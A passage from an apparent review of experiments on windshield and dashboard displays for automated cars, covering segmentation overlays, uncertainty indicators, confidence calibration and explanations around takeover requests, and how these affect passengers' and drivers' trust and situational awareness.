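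A designer also has to decide what to colour, because a segmented image includes the road, the sky and every building. Colley and colleagues chose pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, and in some versions signposts. They found no standard colours. Of 157 papers on segmentation for automated cars, 50 included an example image, and the colours varied between them. In a 2022 experiment, Colley and colleagues coloured pedestrians and cyclists red, vehicles blue and signposts yellow. The colours showed only the type of object, but some viewers liked the red because they thought it meant the car had classified pedestrians as a risk.

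Predictions need their own symbols. *Effect of Visualization of Pedestrian Intention Recognition on Trust and Cognitive Load* (Colley, Bräuner and colleagues, 2020) describes a display that placed a circle above each pedestrian's head. An empty circle meant the car had detected the person but was too far away to judge their intention, and yellow meant the intention was unclear. In the more detailed version, dark blue meant the person was going to cross and light blue meant they would stay on the pavement. A simpler version used purple for both, and one participant called it useless because it didn't show what the pedestrian wanted to do.

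The 2022 display drew a row of arrows along the road for other vehicles and for the car's own planned path. The arrows shaded from blue to pink as the car's uncertainty increased, an early example of the uncertainty displays that the next section covers.

The car can show all of this on a tablet in the centre console, as some production cars already do, or on an augmented-reality windshield display. Tablet users have to match each symbol with a person outside, and one participant in the 2020 study complained that there was sometimes not enough time to do this. A windshield display avoids the problem by placing the symbol on the person. The researchers had to simulate windshield displays in virtual reality or edit the graphics into videos.

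### The case for letting people see mistakes

An overlay colours only what the network has detected. Colley and colleagues argue that it reveals detection problems without a separate warning, because a missed pedestrian stays uncoloured and the colour flickers on a pedestrian the network detects only intermittently. They deliberately left the flicker in when they used real footage.

This has an advantage over a single confidence bar, which can show that the car is struggling but not with what. In Lee and See's terms, an overlay could improve the specificity of trust, because a passenger could trust the car a little less with this pedestrian at this moment and still trust it to hold its lane. For that to happen, the passenger has to:

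1. see the pedestrian through the windshield
2. notice that the colour is missing or flickering
3. conclude that the car has failed to detect the pedestrian reliably
4. trust the car less in this situation.

The first step of the argument is seriously weak. A missing label doesn't help people who have overlooked a pedestrian, because nothing on the display draws their attention to that spot. The argument works best for people who are already watching the road carefully, who need the display least.

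People may also misinterpret what a display leaves out. Colley and colleagues tested two simulated windshield displays, one that coloured signposts and one that left them plain. Viewers thought the car detected static objects better when the signposts were coloured, although the omission in the other display was a design choice. When designers omit objects to reduce clutter, viewers may therefore think the car has missed them.

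When a pedestrian is missing from the display, a viewer may correctly infer that the camera network missed them but still misjudge how the car will drive. Cars often combine cameras with radar and lidar, so the driving policy may still receive a detection of the pedestrian from those sensors. Trusting the car less would then be a mistake. A missing pedestrian justifies less trust only if the display shows the detections that the driving policy uses.

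### Awareness when the display is accurate

*Catch My Drift* (Lindemann, Lee and Rigoll, 2018) reports the only experiment in this section that used a freeze-probe test of awareness. The 32 participants used a simulator in Munich with three-dimensional projection, and the simulated car drove itself without any help from them. Each took four rides of about three minutes through a city, with and without the display, in clear weather and in fog that limited visibility to about 50 metres. The rides included sudden hazards, such as a child who ran out from behind cover and a parked car that pulled out late.

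The display placed several kinds of graphics in the scene:

- outlines around hazards, yellow for possible threats and red for those in the car's path
- red arrows at junctions to show where traffic was coming from
- a bar across the road where the car would stop after braking hard
- cubes above other vehicles, coloured by whether they were behaving safely, unusually or dangerously
- enlarged priority, yield and stop signs on the road surface.

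Panels near the edges of the windshield added information such as the speed limit, whether the car was about to brake and whether it would yield. In the comparison rides, people saw only the speed, the next turn and information about the trip.

The freeze-probe questions included why the car had just slowed down and what it would do next. After each ride, participants rated their own awareness and trust.

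| | Clear, no display | Clear, display | Fog, no display | Fog, display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness test, share of points | 50% | 70% | 39% | 65% |
| Self-rated awareness (1–19) | 10.69 | 13.75 | 8.28 | 13.38 |
| Trust (1–7) | 4.62 | 5.53 | 4.12 | 5.38 |

These are large improvements. People with the display in fog outscored people without it in clear weather. The researchers had also predicted that fog would reduce scores less when the display was on. Scores fell by 5 points with the display and 11 without it, but this difference could easily have arisen by chance.

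Some of the improvement may come from people reading answers off the display. For example, when people were asked which directions cars were entering a junction from, red arrows showed them, and a panel showed whether the car was about to yield. On questions about identifying threats, people gained points for correct answers but lost none for wrong ones, so a display that encouraged them to mark more objects could only raise their scores. A Level 2 driver would also need to notice what the display had missed, which this experiment could not test because the display was accurate throughout.

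The self-ratings also improved, but they matched test performance less closely. Without the display, people who rated their awareness higher tended to score somewhat higher on the test (a correlation of 0.38). With the display, there was no significant relationship. In clear weather, people who were more confident that they had perceived everything relevant scored slightly lower. Lindemann and colleagues suggest that the display may have led people to overestimate their awareness, or that people gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. With 32 participants, the correlations are imprecise, but they are still a reason to be careful with the Ulm University experiments by Colley's group, in which awareness was either self-rated or not measured.

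In the first of these studies to measure situational awareness, Colley and colleagues showed 32 people five online videos of the same simulated city ride, each about 50 seconds long. One video had no display, and the other four used either a tablet or a windshield overlay, with or without coloured signposts. Self-rated awareness on the SART questionnaire averaged 16.25 without a display, 16.94 with the full tablet version and 19.56 with the full windshield overlay. The overlay's score was significantly higher than the other two.

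The parts of the SART score help to explain the windshield's advantage over the tablet. Averaged over the versions with and without signposts, the scores were:

windshield: 14.41 − (12.64 − 17.27) = 19.04

tablet: 12.56 − (13.69 − 18.28) = 17.15

The windshield scored 1.89 points higher, and 1.85 of those points came from people's ratings of how well they understood the situation. People also found it less demanding but said they devoted less attention to it, and these two differences nearly cancelled out. People felt that they understood more with less effort, but it is unknown whether they actually understood more.

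The Ulm group obtained a similar result with 41 people who watched a video of a real street. Their self-rated awareness rose from 16.61 to 21.02. In the larger 2022 experiment, Colley and colleagues divided 216 people in the US into eight groups, one for each combination of detection, prediction and planning displays, including no display, but self-rated awareness did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.51).

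One likely reason is the design of the experiments. In the 2021 studies, every participant saw the ride with and without a display. Comparing the same person's ratings makes small effects easier to detect, but it also lets people guess which version the researchers expect to do better. In the 2022 experiment, each person saw only one version. The groups averaged only 27 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The evidence for better awareness therefore comes mainly from the Munich test.

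### Trust when the display is accurate

Trust rose in all the experiments with accurate displays, although in one the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. These experiments include the Munich simulator study, the 2020 study of pedestrian intentions, and *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?* (Colley, Krauß and colleagues, 2021), which compared four designs. In the last two, people wore virtual-reality headsets and rode in an automated car they could not control. The three Ulm experiments below used the same general questionnaire about trust in automation.

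| Experiment | People and setting | Trust, no display | Trust, display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colley and colleagues, 2020 | 15, virtual reality, five-minute rides | 3.86 | 5.33 with detailed intention symbols on the windshield |
| Colley and colleagues, 2021 | 32, online videos of a simulation | 4.29 | 5.17 with the full windshield overlay |
| Colley and colleagues, 2021 | 20, virtual reality, three-minute rides | 3.80 | 5.41 to 5.69, depending on the design |

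The increase in the online videos is the one that fell just short of significance (adjusted p = 0.051). Neither virtual-reality study measured awareness.

The comparison of four designs suggests that showing the information matters more than where it appears. On each ride, a child, a blind person and a dog unexpectedly crossed the road. One design used a small head-up display with a warning triangle and a message such as "Vehicle brakes, child on street". Another circled the child in turquoise and attached the message to the circle. A third lit up a strip of lights in the child's direction, and the fourth coloured all important road users by priority and added the message when the car had to brake. All four raised trust by a similar amount, though with only 20 participants the study could have missed moderate differences between them. On average, participants ranked the head-up display first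 and the priority colours last among the four designs, but still ahead of no display.

Some of the increase in trust may come from the idea of a display rather than from what it shows. Before the Munich experiment, Lindemann and colleagues surveyed 51 people about automated cars. Respondents first said how much they would trust a car without a windshield display. They then heard about the display and saw sketches of some of its features, but did not ride in a car or a simulator. After this, they said they would trust a car with the display significantly more.

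The display also affected how people rated the driving. In the four-design comparison, the car drove identically on every ride, but people rated its braking and acceleration at 4.05 out of 6 without a display and 5.00 with the turquoise circle. They were also more willing to leave the car in control. This effect is not consistent, as ratings of the driving stayed about the same in the 2020 study.

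None of this shows whether the extra trust was appropriate. The closest thing to a check was asking participants how far away the car could detect people or critical situations, and comparing their estimates with the correct distance. In the 2020 study, the correct answer was 35 metres, and the average estimate was equivalent to roughly 24 metres without a display and 33 metres with the simpler tablet version. In the four-design comparison, where the correct answer was 17 metres, estimates rose from 4.5 metres to between 7 and 9.5. The displays therefore corrected some underestimates of what the car could do. Neither study tested whether a display can correct an overestimate, which is more dangerous for a driver.

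In the Munich results, trust with the display on was almost as high in fog as in clear weather. That was reasonable because the simulated fog did not affect the car. If fog had weakened the car's sensors, the same level of trust would have been overtrust.

A more recent experiment added measures beyond self-report. In *From Black Box to Transparency*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 29 people ride in a driving simulator with no information about the automated system, basic information, or a rich visualization of its intentions and reasoning. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses. They could also brake, which made them more like drivers than the passengers in most of the other studies. The route included two unexpected events, a car ahead slowing abruptly and a pedestrian stepping onto a crossing.

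The rich visualization increased trust in the system's functions and raised its perceived usefulness by 28.5%. People looked around the least when they had no information, which Li and colleagues interpret as a sign that they were out of the loop. This is evidence about attention, but people can look at more of a scene without understanding it better. The researchers also found that pupils were 15.3% smaller with the rich visualization and concluded that it reduced mental effort. Pupils also shrink in brighter light, so a brighter display could have contributed.

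### What happened when the display made real mistakes

The experiments with accurate displays could not test whether seeing failures corrects trust. The 2020 display sometimes marked a pedestrian's intention as unclear, but it never missed a pedestrian within range. Colley and colleagues recommended repeating the experiment with failures.

Two later Ulm experiments did include real errors, because they ran neural networks on video of an actual street. In the first, Colley and colleagues filmed a ride through the centre of Ulm from the passenger seat, with many pedestrians and a parked car that merged into traffic. The 41 participants watched the 3-minute, 37-second video twice, once without an overlay and once overlaid with the network's flickering colours.

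At least one viewer reacted as the designers had hoped, realizing from the overlay "how bad the recognition still works" and admitting to having trusted the car too much without it. Other viewers noticed the flicker but thought it was a flaw in the display, and one asked the designers to reduce or remove it. The researchers learned this from voluntary comments. They did not ask viewers to identify pedestrians the network had missed, so it is unknown how many mistakes people noticed.

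Average trust was almost the same without the overlay (3.31) as with it (3.32), though some people may have gained trust while others lost it. But people rated the car's ability to recognize objects significantly higher when they could see the network's mistakes. They may have expected the network to be worse, or they may have been more impressed by the many objects it coloured than by the ones it missed.

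The errors may have cancelled the gain seen in the simulation, where perfect colours raised trust by almost a point, but the two experiments also differed in their participants, scenes and video length. Showing the same street video with corrected colours would have isolated the effect of the errors.

The 2022 experiment with eight groups is more informative because everyone watched the same ride. Real networks produced the overlay and the pedestrian intention symbols, including their mistakes. The researchers drew the paths of the vehicles by hand, since they knew of no camera-based method for predicting them. The prediction displays had the clearest effects:

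| Rating | Without predictions | With predictions |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognizes all pedestrians (1–7) | 5.65 | 4.51 |
| The car recognizes all vehicles (1–7) | 5.73 | 5.02 |
| Quality of steering (1–7) | 5.99 | 5.64 |
| I would have performed better than the car (1–7) | 3.75 | 4.28 |
| Mental effort (1–20) | 9.89 | 12.40 |
| Too many visualizations (1–7) | 2.53 | 4.16 |

Colley and colleagues suggest that people compared the symbols with their own guesses about who would cross, judged some symbols wrong, and became more critical of the car overall. They call this a halo effect, in which an impression of one quality spreads to others. It could explain why people rated the steering lower even though it was identical in every video. People may also have found the display cluttered and blamed the car for their confusion. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because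 it had no version with the same number of symbols, all of them correct.

Showing the planned path significantly lowered trust, from 3.54 to 3.11 out of 5, while the detection overlay and the predictions had no significant overall effect on it. The researchers drew the path by hand, so a real detection failure cannot explain the drop. The path's pink sections may have made the car seem unsure, or the path may have looked wrong to viewers.

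A planned path may also be hard to interpret on its own. When viewers saw the path without the detection overlay, they found the reasons for the car's behaviour less clear than when they saw no path. Adding the overlay reversed this effect. The researchers tested many outcomes, so the result needs repeating, but it makes sense that an arrow that bends or shortens is easier to understand when the display highlights the cyclist the car is reacting to.

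Colley and colleagues interpret their results as a sign of overtrust. The people who saw no display rated the car about as highly as the others did, and often higher, although they had no information about how it worked. The researchers acknowledge that people may already have had a realistic idea of automated cars, but they consider this unlikely because the participants reported only moderate interest in the technology.

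This interpretation is plausible, but the experiment did not measure overtrust, which would require knowing how much trust the car deserved. The networks in the display did not drive the car. The researchers applied them to the footage after the ride, so a missed pedestrian did not affect what the car did. Lower ratings could mean that people had learned about a real weakness, or that they had underestimated a car that handled the street without trouble.

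A better test would use scenes in which the driving policy depends on the displayed detections, some with everyone detected and some with a pedestrian missed. People would rate their trust after each scene, with or without the display:

effect on specificity = (trust when all detected − trust when one missed)<sub>with display</sub> − (trust when all detected − trust when one missed)<sub>without display</sub>.

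A display that changed trust equally in both kinds of scene would score zero, as Explanation A did in the invented example. This score can't be calculated for the 2021 and 2022 studies because they collected only one set of ratings after each video.

### What short videos can show

Online videos let researchers test many versions of a display cheaply and under identical conditions. They work well for measuring perceived clutter, preferences and first impressions. The 2022 ratings of mental effort and clutter are probably the most useful results of this kind, since a display that annoys people within a few minutes is unlikely to suit a daily commute.

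But the viewers had no other task. The researchers asked them to watch attentively, and software stopped them from skipping ahead. Colley and colleagues' participants had no other task either, although their comparison of four designs begins by observing that passengers will probably read or do other things. A passenger who looks up from a book for two seconds may see a street full of coloured shapes and not have time to find the one pedestrian without colour. Attentive viewers had the best chance of noticing a failure, so the lack of a clear effect on trust in the videos casts some doubt on the argument that visible mistakes correct trust.

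By contrast, studies of attentive viewers may underestimate how much a display improves awareness, because these viewers can already follow most of what happens. Someone who has been reading might benefit much more from an outline around a child near the road, if the display is accurate and they look up in time.

The medium might also affect trust. Colley and colleagues conclude that researchers should take it into account, because trust scores were only around 3 for their 2022 videos, compared with 5.33 for the intention symbols in virtual reality. The comparison doesn't support this advice, though it may be good advice, since the 2022 questionnaire had a maximum score of 5 and a 5.33 was impossible on it.

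Participants watching a video also cannot brake and are in no physical danger. The 2022 researchers still propose their displays for Level 3 cars, where the displays might help people judge whether the car can handle a situation. They also expect people who feel aware of the situation to be less inclined to take over, which they consider an advantage because the automation keeps driving. That may suit a Level 4 passenger, but a Level 3 driver who feels aware and has missed the same cyclist as the car needs to be more inclined to take over.

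## Showing uncertainty and explaining takeover requests

With the displays described so far, people had to infer from a missing outline or a flickering colour that the software was working poorly. A designer can also show the car's uncertainty directly, with a symbol, a row of bars or a change of colour. This is most useful at Level 3, because a driver who sees that the car is nearing its limits has some warning before a takeover request.

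Simulator experiments suggest that uncertainty displays help drivers take over more safely. There is less evidence that explaining a takeover request helps, partly because a driver who has a few seconds to act has little time to listen to an explanation.

### What the car can be unsure of

Suppose a car is approaching a bus stop in fog. Its detector calculates a 70% probability that a shape by the kerb is a pedestrian and a 30% probability that it is a cyclist. Its predictor calculates a 40% probability that the shape will move into the road. The fog also makes the whole system less reliable, because water droplets scatter the lidar's laser pulses.

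When the car is unsure what a detected shape is or where it will go, a windshield display can show that uncertainty next to the road user concerned. Fog adds uncertainty about the whole scene, including people the car has not detected. A pedestrian the detector misses has no label and therefore no confidence score, so marking uncertain detections cannot warn the driver about missed pedestrians. An indicator of the whole system's uncertainty can at least give a general warning.

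### Turning a probability into a display

Designers have to decide how much of a probability to show. In this invented example, a car estimates how likely it is to get through the next stretch of road without help. One display shows a worried face when the estimate falls below 80%, another shows up to seven bars, and a third shows a heartbeat that speeds up as the estimate falls:

beats per minute = 50 + 90 × (1 − estimated probability).

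| Estimated probability of coping | Face | Bars | Heartbeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | hidden | 7 | 53 |
| 90% | hidden | 6 | 59 |
| 60% | visible | 4 | 86 |

When the estimate drops from 97% to 90%, the risk of failure more than triples, from 3% to 10%, but the face stays hidden and the heartbeat rises by only six beats per minute, which most people would miss. A car fit for use at Level 3 should almost always be near the top of this scale, so a display that covers 0 to 100% evenly would barely change when it mattered. It would be better to use more of the display's range to show differences between small risks.

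The designer could print the percentage instead, but in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust*, Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) cite earlier work suggesting that people in cars easily misinterpret percentages. Colley and colleagues coloured the predicted paths of other vehicles, from blue for certain to red for uncertain.

Their display also shows how much a simple picture can leave out. The prediction network calculated six possible paths for each vehicle over the next three seconds and the probability of each path. To avoid clutter, the display drew only the most probable one. If the network predicted a 55% chance that a van would drive straight on and a 45% chance that it would turn left, viewers would see only a line going straight on. The line might turn red, but nothing would show that a left turn was almost as likely.

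Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of variables for the communication of uncertainties using peripheral awareness displays*, point out that drivers have to keep checking an uncertainty display in the instrument cluster (the panel behind the steering wheel) to notice changes, which interrupts whatever else they are doing. The group has therefore also tried a light strip and a vibrating seat, which people can notice while looking elsewhere. These can signal that uncertainty has increased, but are less suited to explaining why.

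### Calibrating the score before showing it

All of these designs assume that the probability is right. A neural network's confidence score usually comes from the softmax function, whose outputs look like probabilities even when they don't match how often the network is correct. Neural networks that classify images are often overconfident.

A score is calibrated if, among all the detections with a score of *s*, the proportion that are correct is also *s*. Developers check this on labelled images that the network did not see in training. In this invented test, the network is overconfident:

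| Network's score | Detections | Correct | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,000 | 850 | 85% |
| 75% | 200 | 130 | 65% |

A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of detections:

(1,000 ÷ 1,200) × 10 + (200 ÷ 1,200) × 10 = 10 percentage points.

A driver who sees "95% sure" would expect one mistake in 20 detections, but the network makes three. One simple correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a constant *T* before applying softmax:

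p<sub>i</sub> = exp(e<sub>i</sub>/T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(e<sub>j</sub>/T).

If the raw scores are 3 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "cyclist", the network's confidence in "pedestrian" is 95% with *T* = 1 and 85% with *T* = 1.73. With two classes, the same value of *T* also lowers 75% to about 65%, so it would correct both rows of the table. Raising *T* lowers the network's confidence in its chosen label without changing the label.

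Calibration has to hold in the conditions where people use the display. A value of *T* chosen on clear days may leave the network overconfident in fog, when the driver most needs an accurate score. Calibration alone also does not make a score useful. In the example, the network is right in 980 of 1,200 cases, so a display that showed "82% sure" for every detection would be almost perfectly calibrated, but nobody could tell which detections to doubt.

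Even a useful, calibrated detection score doesn't measure whether the car will drive safely. Mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian may make no difference if the car stops for both, while a small error in the position of a correctly labelled cyclist could cause a crash. An indicator of whether the driver may have to take over should therefore be calibrated against failures of the whole system. Such failures are rare, so collecting enough of them takes a great deal of driving.

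### A face, seven bars and a heartbeat

Early experiments used one indicator for the whole system. *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013) tested a schematic face with an uncertain expression, which appeared in the instrument cluster in unclear situations. Participants in a driving simulator did other tasks while the car drove but had to work with the automation to drive safely. Some saw the face and others received no uncertainty information, and everyone experienced both a more reliable and a less reliable version of the automation.

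When the automation failed, people who were shown the face had a longer time to collision, the number of seconds before a crash if nothing changes, than those who were not. They also appeared to have better situational awareness and to understand better that the automation could fail, yet they trusted it more.

In the same year, Helldin, Falkman, Riveiro and Davidsson tested a display of seven bars, which could show gradual changes. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) report in *Automation Transparency* that, compared with a control group, drivers with the bars spent longer on other tasks and looked away from the road more, but took over faster.

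Kunze and colleagues then ran a more thorough experiment with 34 people in a driving simulator at Loughborough University. The simulated Level 3 car drove along a motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes while the participants searched for targets on a tablet. Visibility in the fog varied between about 1,000 and 90 metres. For one group, the instrument cluster showed an animated heartbeat that rose from 50 to 140 beats per minute as visibility fell. The screen also flashed red for half a second whenever the rate increased. The other group had no uncertainty display.

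Near the end, in the thickest fog, the car issued a takeover request seven seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle. Another vehicle was passing on the right, so a driver who swerved without checking could have hit it.

| After the takeover request | No display | Heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| First steering, braking or acceleration | 2.36 s | 2.09 s |
| Shortest time to collision | 1.64 s | 2.77 s |
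| Strongest sideways acceleration | 2.45 m/s² | 1.64 m/s² |

The heartbeat group kept a significantly larger safety margin and steered less abruptly. They did not react significantly faster, so the benefit probably came from knowing more about the traffic when they acted.

Two other results support this explanation. Midway through the drive, everyone took a freeze-probe test in a similar traffic situation, without the stopped vehicle. All the displays were blanked first so that people could not read the answers off them. The heartbeat group answered more questions correctly (p = 0.037). Eye tracking showed that when visibility dropped before the takeover, the heartbeat group moved about 22% of their viewing time from the tablet to the road. The control group made no significant change.

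The display had drawbacks. In the period before the request, people spent about 12% of their time looking at the heartbeat. They completed fewer searches than the control group even in clear weather, and they reported more effort. Some particularly disliked having to watch the display constantly. The researchers doubt that drivers would keep watching it over many uneventful trips, and they cite a study in which people who monitored such a display for a long time missed changes in it.

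The experimental conditions also favoured the display. The displayed heart rate followed the simulated visibility exactly, so it could not be miscalibrated, and the car's only failure came when that rate was at its maximum. The experiment did not test what drivers would do if the car failed while the displayed heart rate was slow.

### When lower trust is the better result

The bars in Helldin's experiment reduced trust. Colley and colleagues report this result, and so does *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025). But the 2025 paper's discussion also cites the experiment to support the claim that uncertainty displays increase trust when people use them repeatedly.

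The drivers with the bars trusted the car less and took over faster. This can be better, because a driver who trusts a Level 3 car too much may wait for it to deal with something it cannot handle.

A lower average alone doesn't show that trust became more appropriate, since people might trust the car less in every situation, including those it handles well, and might then stop using it. This probably didn't happen with the bars, as those drivers felt free to look away for longer. They may have felt this way because they were relying on the bars to warn them. If so, they had shifted some of their trust from the car to the display, which is safe only if the bars fall before the car fails.

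Kunze and colleagues provide more direct evidence of better-calibrated trust, because they repeatedly asked people during the drive to rate their trust in the car as a percentage. Trust fell as the fog thickened in the group that had the heartbeat, but did not change with visibility in the group that didn't. In clear conditions, the heartbeat group did not trust the car significantly more than the other group, so the display mainly made trust more specific to the situation. None of the displays in the previous section had been shown to do this.

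It is unclear how much of this effect depended on the heartbeat display. The control group could see the fog whenever they looked up, but they may not have known that it affected the sensors. A third group, told beforehand that the car was less reliable in fog, would have shown whether drivers needed a continuous display or only this information.

The face in Beller's study may have increased trust because it appeared only in unclear situations, so its absence reassured drivers the rest of the time. A row of bars is always visible, and even a small drop reminds the driver that the car can fail. Jansen and colleagues suggest instead that the bars reduced trust because drivers couldn't see what was causing the uncertainty. The experiments also differed in other ways, so neither explanation is certain.

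### Uncertain paths in online videos

The evidence is weaker for passengers. In Colley and colleagues' first experiment in 2023, 280 people in the US each watched one two-minute video of a simulated city ride. One group saw no display, and each of the other twelve saw the paths of vehicles drawn in a different way. The paths were single lines, double lines or cones, with or without a blue-to-red gradient, and with or without a fade to transparent.

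Trust, perceived safety and mental effort did not differ significantly between the groups. People rated their understanding of the car higher when the paths did not fade. According to the paper's summary, colour conveyed uncertainty best, but no option was clearly rated above the others. The researchers chose coloured lines for the next experiment partly because of earlier work.

The gradient in this simulation gave viewers little information about the scene. Every path was blue near the vehicle and red at the far end, because predictions become less certain further into the future. Viewers therefore could not use the red to distinguish a predictable car from an erratic one.

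The second experiment used real footage and a real prediction network and planner. In it, 238 people watched a video of nearly seven minutes that showed the car's own planned path, the predicted paths of other vehicles, both or neither. Average trust was 3.71 out of 5 with the planned path and 3.41 without it. Total self-rated situational awareness did not differ significantly, although people who saw the planned path gave slightly higher ratings in the questionnaire's section on understanding.

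This is the opposite of the 2022 result, in which showing a planned path lowered trust. The researchers had drawn that path by hand over a busy street, while the 2023 path came from a planner and the video showed a calmer town. Either difference could have contributed to the opposite results.

The increase in trust cannot be attributed to the uncertainty information, because the second experiment never showed paths without the uncertainty colours. The colours made at least one viewer doubt that the car could drive. The paths also improved ratings of the driving. People who saw no paths rated the steering at 5.14 out of 7, and those who saw only the predicted paths of other vehicles rated it at 6.03. A human was driving in every video, so these ratings do not measure the planner's performance.

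### Whether the effects last

Most of these experiments lasted one session, but Jansen and colleagues had 50 people in the US watch an eight-minute video every morning and evening for three days, as if they were commuting. The display used the coloured overlay and pedestrian symbols from the 2022 experiment, so it showed uncertainty only indirectly, through the networks' visible mistakes.

Trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.78 on the second and 3.92 on the third. People also felt safer and found the car more predictable. Their self-rated awareness and mental effort did not change.

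The increase in trust therefore held for three days, but the researchers did not follow people up afterwards. More importantly, the study had no control group that watched the same rides without the display, so people may have grown more comfortable simply because they had seen several rides without an accident. Repetition does not always increase trust. Jansen and colleagues mention a simulator study in which it stayed stable over five days of automated driving, but that study differed in too many ways to replace a control group.

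It is also unclear whether the extra trust was appropriate. Of the 25 people who left comments, ten complained about incorrect or unstable symbols. One noticed that the display had marked a statue as a person, and another that it had missed people at a bus stop. Average trust rose despite these errors. Some viewers may have learned that the mistakes rarely affected the ride, or may have stopped taking them seriously.

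None of these studies measured whether the benefits last for drivers. Kunze's participants had one 20-minute drive after their training, and the effort they reported is a reason to expect the benefit to shrink with daily use.

### The seconds after a takeover request

A takeover is a difficult time to give drivers more information. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, a thesis from the University of Southampton, notes that drivers react more slowly after a period of automation and that the sudden change of task sharply increases their workload.

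Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, collect estimates of how long the process takes. In a review of 25 studies of urgent takeovers, drivers had 6.4 seconds on average and reacted after about 3. With more time, a typical sequence might be:

1. The car sounds an alert, and the driver stops reading or playing a game.
2. The driver spends the first 3 to 4 seconds looking at the road.
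3. By 7 to 8 seconds, the driver has both hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals, and confirms the takeover.
4. By 12 to 15 seconds, the driver has glanced at the mirror and instruments.
5. After around 40 seconds, according to one study, the driver has regained stable control.

Drivers rush this sequence when they have to. In one experiment that Wiehr and colleagues describe, people reacted faster with five seconds' warning than with seven, but they took over less well. The drivers in Kunze's study first steered, braked or accelerated a little over two seconds after the request, by which time the car had travelled roughly 70 metres. They had little time to check for the vehicle on their right, so it mattered whether they already knew about it.

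The same limit applies to speech, because at an ordinary rate of about 150 words a minute, the car can say only seven or eight words in three seconds. "Stopped car ahead, vehicle on your right" fits and helps the driver choose what to do. "Please take over because fog is reducing the range of the lidar" is too long, and it describes the sensors rather than the road. Explaining the reason for a request is more likely to be useful before the alert, when it can direct the driver's attention, or afterwards, when the driver can learn from it.

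### Giving the reason before or during the takeover

Wiehr and colleagues compared some of these options with 23 people aged 21 to 29 in a driving simulator. The participants played a number game on a tablet while the car drove towards roadworks. In every version, a beep 15 seconds before the roadworks marked the takeover request. Two versions added a spoken message 15 seconds before the beep, either a general notice that a request was coming or one with a reason, such as a car ahead that had been changing lanes erratically. In another version, the driver heard the reason only after the beep.

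| Version | Average rank (1 = best, 4 = worst) | Time pressure (20-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Beep only | 3.61 | 6.57 |
| Beep, then reason | 2.83 | 5.53 |
| Early notice, then beep | 1.87 | 2.48 |
| Early notice with reason, then beep | 1.70 | 5.35 |

People clearly preferred the early versions. Adding a reason to the early notice made no significant difference to the ranking, so they mainly valued the extra time. The four versions differed significantly in time pressure, which was lowest for the early notice without a reason. Trust and the other measures of workload did not differ significantly.

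The reason may have helped so little because the message was long. The example about the erratic car is 35 words, which takes about 14 seconds to say at 150 words a minute. Drivers who heard it after the beep would have been listening for almost all the time they had to take over. One driver said they knew what to do when the beep sounded but forgot because the explanation distracted them.

This was a serious failure because drivers most need to understand the request itself. Carsten (2018) argues that people must understand when the car requires them to monitor and when it requires them to actively intervene before their trust can be well calibrated. A reason that obscures the instruction makes it harder for them to understand what they must do.

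The study reports no measures of awareness or of driving after the takeover, so the preferred version was not necessarily the safest. The pandemic also ended the experiment with fewer than half of the planned 48 participants. Wiehr and colleagues cite two earlier studies of effects on driving. In one, a sound before the takeover request led drivers to look at the road more and stop their other task earlier. In the other, drivers who received an early spoken and visual explanation of an appropriate manoeuvre responded faster and had a longer time to collision. That explanation covered what to do next, and a driver can act on it without understanding why the automation reached its limit.

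A car can explain a problem early only if it can predict it. Roadworks may be on its map, but the researchers acknowledge that no car can predict half a minute ahead that someone nearby will run a red light. An indicator of general uncertainty does not need such a specific prediction, so it could prepare a driver for trouble that the car cannot yet identify, but only if the uncertainty score rises before the trouble starts.

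### Giving the reason afterwards

An explanation given after a takeover cannot distract the driver from it. Körber and colleagues (2018), in *Why do I have to drive now?*, tested such explanations with 40 people in a driving simulator. All of them experienced three takeovers, some with more obvious causes than others, and half received an explanation after each one.

The people who received explanations felt that they better understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers. But the explanations did not increase their trust or acceptance of the car. The control group's trust did not change after the takeovers, while the group with explanations trusted the car less after a takeover caused by roadworks.

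Körber and colleagues conclude that the explanations had no impact on trust, and a drop in one of three situations is weak evidence of an effect. It would still make sense for explanations to lower trust. A driver who receives no reason might treat the request as a one-off, while a driver who learns that the car cannot handle roadworks knows that it will happen again. That driver would be right to trust the car less near roadworks, but not everywhere.

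The result for understanding is also limited because people rated their own understanding. A more demanding test would show them new scenes, including other roadworks, and ask them to predict where the car would need help. If explanations improved those predictions, drivers could look up from their tablets before the next request.

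## Telling people what the car is doing and why

People in an automated car may not see why it has stopped or changed lanes, even when it can handle the situation without help. The car can explain such manoeuvres in a sentence, spoken or shown on a screen. Some evidence suggests that giving a reason works better than only announcing the manoeuvre. The effect on trust is less consistent. Researchers often assume that explanations raise trust by improving awareness of the traffic, but none of the experiments below properly tested this.

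### Five questions about one event

Suppose a car brakes sharply because a pedestrian is about to step out from behind a stopped bus. An explanation could answer any of five questions:

| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| What is the car doing? | "The car is braking." |
| Why is it doing that? | "The car is braking because a pedestrian is about to cross." |
| What has it perceived? | "Pedestrian detected behind the bus." |
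| What will it do next? | "The car will wait until the pedestrian has crossed." |
| What would have happened otherwise? | "If the car had kept going, it might have hit the pedestrian." |

Another version of the last question is about different circumstances instead of a different action, and an answer might be "If the pedestrian had stayed on the pavement, the car would have kept going." The counterfactual explanations generated from decision trees are of this kind.

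The reason is the hardest of these answers to supply faithfully, because the designer has to know what actually caused the braking.

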